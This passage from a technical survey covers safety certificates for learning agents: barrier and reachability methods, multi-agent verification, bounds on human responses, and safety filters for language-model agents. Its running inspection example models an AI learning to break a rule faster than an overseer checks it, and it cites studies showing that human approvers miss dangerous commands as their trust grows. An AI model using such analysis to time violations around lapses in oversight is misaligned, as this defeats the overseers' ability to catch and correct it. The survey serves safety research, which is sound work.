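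A general recipe for Lyapunov functions that prove convergence is also unlikely. Biggar and colleagues consider learning rules that reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, with a Lyapunov function that falls at every step. If players could compute both the rule and the function efficiently at each state, finding an equilibrium would become a kind of local search with measurable progress. The complexity classes PPAD and CLS would then be equal, which most complexity theorists believe is false. This doesn't rule out a general recipe for functions that only prove a path stays within bounds.

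We can also accept tests that don't decide every case. A test that returns either "safe" or "don't know" can still be correct every time, and all the certificates in use are of this kind.

Limiting the time horizon also helps, because a simulation with strict error bounds can usually show whether a path becomes unsafe by a given time. Achieving those bounds may take a lot of computation, though. Andrade and colleagues' bound on the gap between multiplicative weights and the replicator equation grows exponentially with the number of steps. They could therefore prove only that multiplicative weights can simulate programs for a limited number of steps, and they left open whether it is Turing complete.

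The construction also depends on exact arithmetic. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the dynamics can store unlimited memory only in ever smaller differences between strategies. Noise or rounding would erase these differences. For real learners, the amount of computation required is a much more pressing problem than undecidability.

### How the cost grows with dimension

With 100 grid points per dimension, the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion needs 10⁸ cells in four dimensions and 10¹² in six. Sampling only the faces of a box, as Czechowski and Oliehoek do, removes just one dimension. A 20-dimensional box has 40 faces, and five points per direction means 5¹⁹, or about 1.9 × 10¹³, samples on each of them. Their traffic-light check used 1,000 samples and took half an hour on 32 processors. At that speed, the costs would be:

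| Dimensions | Grid cells | Memory at 4 bytes per cell | Samples on all faces | Time to evaluate the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes | 20 | 36 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes | 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 37,500 | 19 hours |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ bytes | 7.6 × 10¹⁴ | 44 million years |

The samples also cover each face less well as the dimension grows. The greatest distance from a point on a face to the nearest sample rises from 4.3 seconds in four dimensions to 10.9 seconds in 20, so the Lipschitz condition that would turn the check into a proof becomes 2.5 times stricter.

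Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that the guarantees may still be computable for large networks if only a few of their parameters change. For instance, a controller could use a large pre-trained network and retrain only its last layer during operation. This helps only if that layer is tiny. With 100 weights, even two sample values per weight would require more than 10²⁹ samples per face.

### Splitting the system, or treating learners as a crowd

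If the parts of a system don't affect one another, we can analyse each part separately. When they do interact, we can often separate them by giving each a fixed portion of whatever they share.

Suppose one overseer is responsible for ten AI systems, each with its own checking rate and violation rate and the same payoffs as in the inspection example. The joint state has 20 dimensions. The overseer can raise the ten checking rates by a total of 0.5 per unit of time. If it reserves 0.05 of this for each AI, the problem splits into ten separate two-dimensional problems, which need 100,000 grid cells altogether instead of 10⁴⁰. If there is no checking at the start, each AI's violation rate can then be at most 5.5%, as in the viability calculation for a single AI.

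This guarantee is valid, but it rejects some safe states. Suppose one AI starts with a violation rate of 10% and the other nine with 4%. The reserved share is too small for the first AI. An overseer who considered all ten together could raise that AI's checking rate by 0.1 per unit of time and still have 0.044 left for each of the others, which is enough for violation rates of up to 4.3%.

If the learners are identical, we can instead count how many are in each state. A hundred AI systems that each either comply or violate have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, but the number of violators can take only 101 values. For very large groups, mean-field methods track only the share or density of agents in each state. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) describes barrier functions that apply to the density of a population. The resulting safety filter takes no more computation for a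 million agents than for a hundred. The method is still in development, so there are no results yet to compare with others.

A limit on the density doesn't protect individuals, because two robots can collide even if the average density around them is low. A finite group also fluctuates around its average. If each of 100 AI systems has an independent 25% chance of committing a violation in each round, there is about a 10% chance that more than 30 will do so in the same round. With 10,000 systems, the chance that more than 30% will do so is negligible.

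Assuming that all learners behave identically can also give the wrong long-run behaviour. Suppose the two robots at the one-lane bridge both follow the replicator equation, with a payoff of 1 for entering alone, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. If both start with exactly the same probability of entering, both probabilities approach 50%, and the robots keep colliding in a quarter of the rounds. If the probabilities differ at all, one robot eventually almost always enters and the other almost always waits, an outcome that a model with a single shared probability would miss.

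### One barrier function for any number of agents

Collisions are local, so a robot mostly needs information about its neighbours. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses this to define a graph control barrier function h, whose inputs are the states of one agent and of the other agents within its sensing radius R. Every agent uses the same function and must satisfy the usual inequality h' ≥ −αh.

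The set of neighbours changes as agents move, which could make h jump from positive to negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that an agent at distance R has no effect on h or its gradient, so its influence grows smoothly from zero as it comes closer. They also allow for as many neighbours as can fit within distance R without colliding, so a safe agent never has to ignore one. Under these conditions, they prove that a single function can guarantee safety for a group of any size.

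Zhang and colleagues' algorithm trains one neural network to represent h and another to control the agents. It labels a state as safe if the current controller avoids collisions for a fixed number of steps, usually 32. This finite-horizon test approximates the set of states from which the agents can stay safe. When the researchers reduced the horizon to 4 steps, many more agents collided.

The networks were trained on 8 agents, which took about three hours, and tested on up to 1,024. In the most crowded settings with over 1,000 agents, more than 80% of the agents avoided collisions, which could still leave about 200 that collided. In a less crowded space with up to 128 obstacles, over 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals safely. For comparison, a central quadratic program that corrects all agents together became too slow beyond 32 agents.

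The theorem covers any number of agents, but it assumes that the inequality holds in every possible state for groups of every size. Training the networks on 8 agents doesn't establish this, so the trained networks don't have the theorem's guarantee. In tests, six real drones exchanged positions 32 times without a collision. If the exchanges were independent, this only rules out a collision probability above about 9% per exchange, at 95% confidence.

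Zhang and colleagues also tested a hand-designed barrier function, with full braking as a fallback. Nearly all the agents stayed safe, but few reached their goals. The method has a safety proof, but the proof does not account for finite time steps, which Zhang and colleagues suspect caused the remaining collisions.

The trained controller needs no messages between agents because it relies on all of them running the same policy. If one agent kept learning and changed its policy, the others' predictions would no longer hold. A filter that checked all the agents' actions together could let them keep learning, but it would require the central calculation again.

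More recent work also uses local certificates. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats a group as safe if every neighbourhood in it is safe, and builds symmetries into the network so that it doesn't have to learn them from examples. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses the GCBF+ controller for larger tasks, but leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because they can cause agents to block one another indefinitely.

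*Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets agents join or leave a group while it is operating. The method predicts the agents' motion and guarantees that the group can always return to a safe state. It was tested in simulation and on a line of miniature race cars. This guarantee is weaker than one that the group never enters the unsafe set, because it allows the group to be temporarily unsafe if a change in membership makes this necessary.

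### Neural approximations and how to check them

A neural network can also approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi value function. Training adjusts the network until it roughly satisfies the recursion at sampled states, so there is no need to store a value in every grid cell. Problems like the 18-dimensional version of the Deception Game can then be attempted, but without a guarantee.

A network's design can rule out some errors. At the end of the time horizon, the value must equal l(x), the signed distance to the unsafe set. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2025), cited in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describes a network that always meets this condition, though its values at earlier times can still be wrong.

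If we knew that the network's error never exceeded ε, we could accept only states with a computed value of at least ε, and all of them would be safe. Random tests can't provide such a bound, but they can support a weaker claim. Suppose we draw 10,000 random states that the network accepts, simulate the controller from each and see no failures. We can then be 95% confident that the controller fails from less than 0.03% of the accepted states. This guarantee applies only to starting states drawn at random, so it doesn't cover states that a learner seeks out. If there is an opponent, the tests must also include the opponent's worst responses.

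A proof has to cover every state in a region. Zhang and colleagues call this "difficult, if not impossible" for their own networks, since verifying a neural network is NP-complete. Exact solvers therefore tend to work only for small networks.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) presents a faster test that can handle larger networks. The test bounds each nonlinear part of the network between two linear functions, then combines these bounds into a linear lower bound on the barrier condition. A linear function over a box reaches its minimum at a corner, so the minimum of this lower bound is easy to compute. If that minimum is positive, the condition holds throughout the box.

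The barrier condition also contains products, because h' multiplies the gradient of h by the velocity. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) can't be negative, so

ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀,

which is again a linear bound. As with interval arithmetic, loose bounds can make a valid barrier function fail the test. Dividing the box into smaller ones makes them tighter, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the dimension.

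Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, reduce the problem by giving each agent its own barrier function h_i and checking the agents one at a time. The condition for agent i is

h_i' ≥ Σ_j μ_ij h_j,

where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours, and the weights μ_ij on the neighbours can't be negative. If all the functions start at zero or above, none can be the first to become negative. When h_i reaches zero, every remaining term on the right is zero or positive, so h_i can't fall any further.

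Zhou and colleagues train the controllers and barrier functions together, then use the verifier Marabou to search for states that violate the conditions. They add each counterexample and 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data, and repeat until Marabou finds no more. The process took about 37 minutes for a line of three vehicles following a leader and two hours for six followers. With 30, it didn't finish within the limits of their computer.

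They therefore reuse the networks from the three-vehicle system for 30 and 300 vehicles, without further training or verification. Their theorem allows this only if each vehicle in the new system corresponds to a different vehicle in the verified one, with the same neighbours and dynamics. The larger systems have too many vehicles to meet this condition, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. The safety conditions are local, so a version of the theorem that lets many vehicles share a counterpart may be provable.

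Even for three vehicles, the proof depends on an assumption about the model's error. Marabou checks a neural network that approximates the vehicles' motion, and Zhou and colleagues add a safety margin to cover the network's error. They measure this error only at points on a grid and assume that it never exceeds the largest measured value anywhere else. A strict proof would also have to bound the error between the grid points.

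## How can uncertain human adaptation be built into a guarantee?

Engineers can measure how far a vehicle's motion departs from their model of it. People are harder to model because they learn, form habits and stop paying attention. A guarantee that involves them therefore holds only if they stay within a human action bound, the set of responses the guarantee allows for. Engineers can certify almost nothing if the bound includes everything a person might do, but people will sometimes act outside a narrow bound.

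In the inspection example, the main uncertainty is how fast the overseer responds. In the viability calculation, r was the fastest rate at which the overseer could raise the checking rate x, and we assumed the overseer would use it when necessary. As a human action bound, r becomes the slowest response we allow for. Whenever x is below 0.2, the overseer must raise it by at least r per unit of time, and once x reaches 0.2, it must stay at or above that level. With the same formula and no checking at first, r = 0.05 allows a violation rate of up to 5.5%, but r = 0.02 allows only 0.29%.

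Suppose a designer assumes r = 0.05 and certifies an AI that initially breaks the rule in 5% of rounds. If r is really 0.02, the overseer needs ten units of time to reach a checking rate of 20%, and violations peak at 89%. A designer who assumes 0.02 avoids this, but can certify only an AI that initially breaks the rule in fewer than about one round in 350.

### Guarding against everything a driver could do

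The most cautious bound on a human driver's behaviour allows every movement the car can physically make. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, tested this bound on a full-size self-driving car. The test car and another car started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as they might near a motorway exit. The other car was simulated for safety, and a person steered it with a joystick, sometimes swerving straight at the test car.

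The controller corrected the planned path only when a Hamilton–Jacobi value V, which took about 70 hours to compute in advance, came close to zero. In theory V should never have become negative, but it did, even when the controller switched to the best possible evasive manoeuvre. In one case V fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A value of −0.3 means the cars would overlap by 30 centimetres if the other driver did everything possible to collide.

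The error was in the model of the test car, which assumed that the car could turn its wheels instantly. Turning them from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds. Leung and colleagues considered intervening earlier, at values of V above 0.5. But V is only about 0.5 when the cars start side by side, so the test car could never have swapped lanes, even with a considerate driver next to it. The bound was already causing unnecessary manoeuvres, as a human driver who stayed in lane but slightly off centre could make the test car swerve.

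### Leaving out unlikely responses

To narrow the bound, we need a model of what people tend to do. A common choice is the noisily rational model, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. If Q(u) is the value of action u to the person, then

P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ e^(βQ(u′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

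Suppose an overseer can investigate a warning or ignore it, and investigating is better by 1. The probability of ignoring it is then 1/(1 + e^β), which is 50% for β = 0, 27% for β = 1 and 4.7% for β = 3. We can bound the responses that the guarantee has to cover by including only those with a probability of at least 5%. The guarantee then has to cover an ignored warning when β is 1, but not when β is 3.

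*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses such a threshold to predict where a pedestrian might walk. It treats all actions above the threshold as equally possible and ignores the rest. The state includes the robot's belief, as in the analysis of learning times by Bajcsy and colleagues, and here that belief determines which actions count as likely next.

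In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the robot knows of two possible goals, but the person walks straight between them to a third. An ordinary Bayesian predictor multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, so a long series of steps straight ahead looks very unlikely even though each one is moderately likely. The robot therefore plans a path through where the person is about to be and collides. With the threshold, each step straight ahead is likely enough to count, and the robot keeps clear. Bansal and colleagues also demonstrated this with a real robot and a person.

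The method works without exact probabilities, as long as every action above the threshold for this particular person is also above it under the robot's belief. The prediction then contains every place the person could reach through those actions.

But people sometimes take unlikely actions, and they have many chances to do so over a whole path. If the excluded actions have a combined probability of 1% per step, a person has a 63% chance of taking at least one of them within 100 steps. A threshold that looks strict for one decision can therefore give a very weak guarantee over a long interaction.

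### Widening the bound after a surprise

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) interprets β as a measure of how well the robot's model fits the person. Someone who takes a detour around a spill may be rational, but looks irrational to a robot that can't see the spill. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every movement. Older observations gradually lose weight, because the model may fit well at one moment and badly at the next.

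In the example of the overseer and the warning, suppose we give a 99% probability to β = 10 and 1% to β = 0. The predicted chance of an ignored warning is then 0.5%, so a bound with a 5% threshold excludes that response. If the overseer does ignore a warning, the probability of β = 0 jumps to 99%, and the predicted chance of another ignored warning rises to almost 50%. The bound now includes this response, but it changed only after the overseer had violated it, so updating protects against a second ignored warning but not the first.

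Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared their method with two drones whose β was fixed, one at 0.05 and one at 10:

- When the drone knew the person's goal and there were no obstacles, all three methods were about equally safe.
- When people avoided a spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and also arrived sooner. Both fixed versions came closer to the person.
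- When people walked to a goal that the drone didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

The people in these recordings couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that they won't. The method also underestimates risk. The planner accepts a path if the chance of a collision is at most 1% at each moment, but the chance over the whole path can be higher. With ten independent moments at 1% each, it would be 9.6%. Human movement is continuous, so the risks at different moments overlap and the true figure is usually lower. Fisac and colleagues also point out that the drone keeps replanning, so it can abandon a path that becomes riskier.

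### Leaders and followers

Drivers react to each other, and a robot that assumes nobody will ever make room for it may wait forever at a busy roundabout. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore models the human driver as either a follower, who responds to the robot's plan, or a leader, who chooses first and expects the robot to adapt. The robot estimates the role together with β, drops trajectories with a predicted probability below 0.001, and guards against the full range of steering and acceleration in the rest. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, β falls and this range widens until it includes everything the car can do.

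They compared this adaptive bound with the full one in 20 simulated encounters per case. The numbers are the average number of time steps in which the safety controller overrode the planner:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full bound | Roundabout, adaptive bound | Highway, full bound | Highway, adaptive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
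| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions in any of these cases. But without the confidence estimate, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. With the confidence estimate but no roles, it never collided, but it overrode the planner about as often as it did with the full bound, because even a cooperative driver seemed unpredictable.

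Twenty encounters without a collision rule out only a collision probability above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Tian, Sun and colleagues also applied the method to 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. The adaptive bound flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the full bound did, but the drivers still entered states that the adaptive bound would have forbidden.

The adaptive bound also has a theoretical gap, because after each observation the robot looks up the unsafe set for its current bound as if that bound would never change. If the driver then turns out to be distracted, the larger unsafe set may already contain the cars' present state, and the robot may have no way to escape. "Deception Game", by Hu and colleagues, avoids this by including future changes of belief in the calculation.

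The same thing can happen in the inspection example. If we assume r = 0.1, a start with no checking and 10% violations is safe. Suppose we discover after one unit of time that r is 0.05. Violations have reached 21%, and the overseer is already responding at full speed, so the discovery doesn't help unless we can also slow the AI's learning. Slowing it to 42% of its normal speed at this point would still keep violations below 30%. After 1.7 units of time it would be too late, so the guarantee also needs a bound on how long it takes us to discover the true r.

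### Bounds learned from data

Designers can train a model of human behaviour instead of writing one by hand. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) trains a neural network to predict how a person will move, given what the robot plans to do. Its method, SLIDE, uses these predictions so that the robot may influence people to get its own task done faster, but only while it still has a safe way out.

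In the simulation, a human arm and a robot arm reach for objects on a table with two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person wants a different type of object from the robot's. If the robot reaches for a bottle, the person tends to switch to a mug and moves out of the way.

SLIDE bounds the person's actions using the network's predictions. It takes every kind of behaviour with a high enough predicted probability, finds the likely movements of each kind, and lets an imaginary adversary use any force within the range of those movements. The person can apply forces over a range of 20 units at each of two joints. The bound averaged about 8 units wide when the network was given the robot's plan, compared with 12.5 without it. It widened to almost 13 while the person was changing objects, so the robot became more careful when people were hardest to predict.

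Each row below summarises 1,000 random trials:

| Robot's method | Simulated person | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Can be influenced | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Guard against every movement | Can be influenced | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predict without the robot's plan | Can be influenced | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Can be influenced | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
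| SLIDE | Never changes objects | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Goes for the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

The differences between 1.4%, 1.5% and 1.9% are small enough to be chance. The stubborn person caused no extra collisions, because the network still assigned a fairly high probability to staying with the same object. The last person did the opposite of everything in the training data, and collisions doubled.

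Even the robot that guarded against every movement sometimes collided, because neural networks only approximate the value function. SLIDE's bound may also be wrong. It describes how people respond when the robot simply heads for the nearest object, but SLIDE may choose a different movement, and the person may respond differently to that.

The probability threshold in SLIDE is also a design choice, so nobody knows how often real people's behavior would fall outside the bound. Pandya and colleagues suggest calibrating the predictions in future work. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which sets a bound by ranking past observations. Suppose we have measured how quickly 99 overseers raised their checking rates when violations increased. If the next overseer is effectively a random draw from the same population, there is a 5% chance that they will be slower than the fifth-slowest. We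 can then use the fifth-slowest rate as r, and the guarantee will hold for 95% of overseers.

This needs no theory of how people think, but it requires the new overseer to be in the same situation as the overseers we measured. If we measured them in their first week and the new overseer has watched the AI behave well for a year, the 5% no longer applies.

### People as learners

To predict such changes, we could model the person's learning as well as their actions. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat what a person believes about a robot as a state θ that changes with experience:

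θ_{t+1} = f_L(θ_0, everything the person has seen and done so far).

For someone steering a robot arm, θ might describe how strongly the arm responds to commands and whether it drifts to one side. Because nobody can observe θ directly, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues assume that people are noisily rational given their current θ, and train a neural network for f_L to make the observed actions as likely as possible.

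Training the network is difficult because the best way to steer changes with θ, so every candidate for f_L requires solving a new control problem at every time step. The method simplifies the arm's motion to linear equations and the person's goals to quadratic costs. The best action then has a known formula, and the network can be trained by ordinary gradient methods.

The robot uses this model to teach. It executes the average of the person's command and its own, choosing its command to move θ quickly towards the truth. To train the model, 12 people learned to steer a real robot arm without help. Another 10 people steered the arm through four goals with and without teaching, in three attempts of about a minute each. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift to one side, and the teaching robot exaggerated this drift at first, which made it easier to notice. With teaching, people's commands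 were significantly closer to the best possible ones (p = 0.001), but the participants didn't feel they had learned faster or understood the robot better.

Ten people with technical backgrounds are a small sample, and the model describes an average learner. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues warn that the model may fail for people unlike those in the data. If someone has a bias that the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the robot may also influence them in unintended ways.

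A guarantee would need a limit on the error of f_L, which this work doesn't provide. In the inspection example, suppose a fitted model predicts that the overseer will respond at r = 0.05. If we know that the error is at most 0.01, we have to plan for 0.04, and the highest safe starting rate falls from 5.5% to 3.4%. If the error could be 0.03, it falls to 0.29%. Teaching that raised the overseer's slowest response from 0.02 to 0.05 would make the highest safe starting rate 19 times as high.

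### What overseers do when a system seems reliable

Recent studies of people who work with AI coding agents suggest that overseers become less responsive over time. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Several had begun by checking the output carefully and stopped when it kept being right. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, but the interviews don't show how long this renewed attention lasts.

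The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, visibly failed or contained a hidden defect. Participants easily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Sometimes they had run only generic checks, and sometimes they had misread evidence of the defect. Like the people learning to steer the robot arm, they judged their own understanding poorly.

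Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve individual actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

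Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and the test can't separate growing trust from fatigue. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Its figures from ordinary use are consistent with these results, though, with users approving 97% of requests for single actions. But they rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans.

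Experience may also change how people check. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, based on millions of interactions. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have moved from checking everything to watching for trouble. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, adds that manual approval was the default setting. Some users may simply have changed a setting they never liked.

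These findings affect the inspection example, where we assumed that a check always catches a violation. Suppose instead that a check catches a share c of violations, and that a missed violation gives the AI the same payoff as an unchecked one. The AI's expected gain from violating is then 1 − 5cx. With c = 0.136, the gain is still 0.32 when the overseer checks every round, so violations keep rising however fast the overseer responds. To remove this gain under full checking, the AI's loss when caught would have to be at least (1 − c)/c, which is 4.9 for a catch rate of 17% and 19 for a catch rate of 5%. The catch rates come from a coding test and the payoffs are made up, but the calculation shows that a guarantee needs a bound on how well people check as well as how often.

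### Delay, learning speed and overseers who never respond

Suppose now that checks do work, but the overseer takes some time to notice a problem. During a delay of d units without checking, the log odds of a violation rise by d. The AI may also learn faster or slower than expected. If we multiply its learning speed by η, a start with no checking is safe exactly when

logit(y) + η(0.1/r + d) ≤ logit(0.3).

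From y = 0.1, the log odds can rise by 1.35 before violations reach the limit, so η must be at most 1.35/(0.1/r + d). This gives:

| Slowest response r | Delay d | Highest safe violation rate with η = 1 | Highest safe η from y = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 13.6% | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5.5% | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.1% | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.29% | 0.27 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.22 |
| 0 | Any | None above 0% | 0 |

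The safe starting violation rate falls exponentially as the response gets slower, while the safe learning speed falls only in proportion to r when there is no delay. Slowing the AI's learning is therefore often more practical than requiring an extremely low violation rate at the start. With r = 0.02 and no delay, an AI that starts with a 10% violation rate is safe if it learns at about a quarter of its normal speed.

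We can also work out how long an overseer may stop checking after a quiet period. If violations have fallen to 0.1% and the overseer can still respond at r = 0.05, the AI may go unchecked for about 4 units of time before the response has to begin. If the quiet period has slowed the overseer to r = 0.02, the limit is about 1 unit, so the AI's good behaviour has made the same lapse in checking more dangerous.

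In the last row of the table, the overseer may never respond. As in the invariance test, any positive violation rate then eventually passes 30%, and a smaller η only delays this. If the bound on human actions allows doing nothing, no choice of starting point can fix the problem, so the guarantee has to restrict the AI as well.

One restriction is a timer that lets the AI learn for 1.35/η units of time, starting from y = 0.1, without a human response. Its learning then stops, and resumes only while the checking rate is at least 20%, when violations can no longer rise. This keeps violations within the limit even if no one ever responds. But it works only if we know η and y well enough to set the timer, and if the AI can't keep learning after the timer runs out. Stopping the learning also doesn't stop the violations, so an AI that has reached 30% will keep breaking the rule in 30% of rounds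 until someone intervenes. To prevent that, we would have to stop the AI from acting, or change its payoffs so that it gains nothing from an unchecked violation.

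## Do the methods work for AI agents and conversations under human oversight?

If people may fail to respond, guaranteeing safety requires restricting the AI itself. One way is to add a safety filter that allows an action only if it leaves a safe way to continue. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose such a filter for AI systems that interact with people, including chatbots. Researchers have since tried related methods on driving agents, text generation, tool use and long conversations.

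### A game between a person and an AI

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values, which an AI should serve as well as it can, from critical needs, which it must never violate. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may pick a metal one and later put it in the microwave. A safe chatbot would tell the child at the start to take a microwave-safe bowl, just as a car has to brake while it can still stop in time.

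The state has three parts:

- the state of the world, such as which bowl the child is holding
- the person's internal state, meaning their beliefs and intentions
- the AI's internal state z, such as the vector of numbers into which a language model converts the conversation so far.

All three change as the person and the AI act. The AI has direct access only to z, so the filter uses only z. A human action bound lists the responses that the filter must account for in each state.

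This bound can't include everything a person might do. A child who has just heard that metal is dangerous could still microwave a metal bowl, and if the bound includes this, no advice about microwaves is safe. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could exclude reckless behaviour, such as harmful actions whose consequences the person understands.

The inferred failure set F contains every internal state in which the AI judges that a critical need may be going unmet. The maximal safe set contains every internal state z from which some policy keeps the state out of F forever, whatever the person does within the bound. This set is a discriminating kernel in the AI's representation of the interaction instead of in physical space.

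The filter consists of a fallback policy aimed only at avoiding failure, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still succeed after a proposed action, and a rule that replaces any action the monitor rejects. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor accepts the starting state, the AI's internal state never enters F, for any task policy and any human behaviour within the bound. The proof uses the same induction as for other safety filters. The fallback doesn't have to be good, but a poor one, such as refusing to answer, makes the filter intervene more often.

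### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the AI's estimate of the situation, so the child can still be in danger if that estimate is wrong. If the chatbot never suspects that the bowl is metal, its internal state can stay out of F while the microwave catches fire.

Two further conditions would extend the guarantee to the world. The AI's representation must never rule out the true situation, and F must include every internal state that is compatible with an unmet need. Any real failure would then put z in F, which the filter prevents. But a chatbot can rarely rule out that its user is coming to some harm, so it would usually start in F, and the safe set would be empty. Designers therefore have to leave some possible harms out of F, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

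The theorem also assumes that the monitor predicts correctly whether the fallback will succeed. Bajcsy and Fisac propose to base the monitor on a value function V, which satisfies

V(z) = max_u min_a min{ ℓ(z), E_o[V(f(z, u, a, o))] }.

Here u is the AI's action, a is the person's response, o is what the AI observes next, f gives its next internal state, and ℓ(z) is the current margin from F. E_o is an average over possible observations, but the safe set is supposed to exclude failure in every case.

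Suppose the AI's next observation has a 90% chance of revealing a situation with V = 1 and a 10% chance of revealing one with V = −1, where failure is unavoidable. The average is 0.8, so the filter accepts the action despite a 10% chance of failure. If the better situation had V = 10, the average would be positive even with a 90% chance of failure. Using the minimum over observations instead of the average would fix this, but the filter would then block many more actions.

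Bajcsy and Fisac expect that we will have to make do with statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because it is hard to say exactly how uncertain a learned model is. They add that even high-confidence assurances leave room for very rare disasters.

### A guardrail that steers instead of refusing

Most guardrails for language models classify an output and block it if it looks harmful. But an AI driving a car can cause a crash by refusing to act. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained ReGuard, a guardrail with both a monitor and a fallback policy.

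Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train ReGuard, a small language model with about a billion parameters, to estimate V. In their main test, another language model drives a simulated car past obstacles by choosing to steer left, steer right or go straight. The driver reads only a text description of the scene, and the state is a numerical encoding of that text. The unsafe set consists of collisions and leaving the road. During training, the simulator supplies the true distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, so ReGuard learns from what happens to the car rather than from how dangerous the text sounds.

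ReGuard's V has no opponent and treats any person as a fixed part of the environment, so its ideal safe set is a viability kernel, not a discriminating kernel.

These are the results when each policy drove the car the whole time:

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the exact simulator state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
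| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the policy that was given the exact state, and did far better than much larger models without special training. Its monitor was less reliable, rejecting only 56% of the actions that would have left ReGuard's own fallback unable to prevent a failure. The monitor overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, and the theorem requires its prediction of that ability to be correct.

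Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for three Llama language models of different sizes, and ReGuard gave the highest success rate with each. They compared it with a conventional guardrail trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. That guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could end the simulation just before a crash. Adding a good recovery policy hardly improved its success rate, because its warnings often came too late for recovery. This supports the central idea of viability theory, that a monitor has to detect states from which failure can no longer be avoided, as well as failures themselves.

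In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the small model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference.

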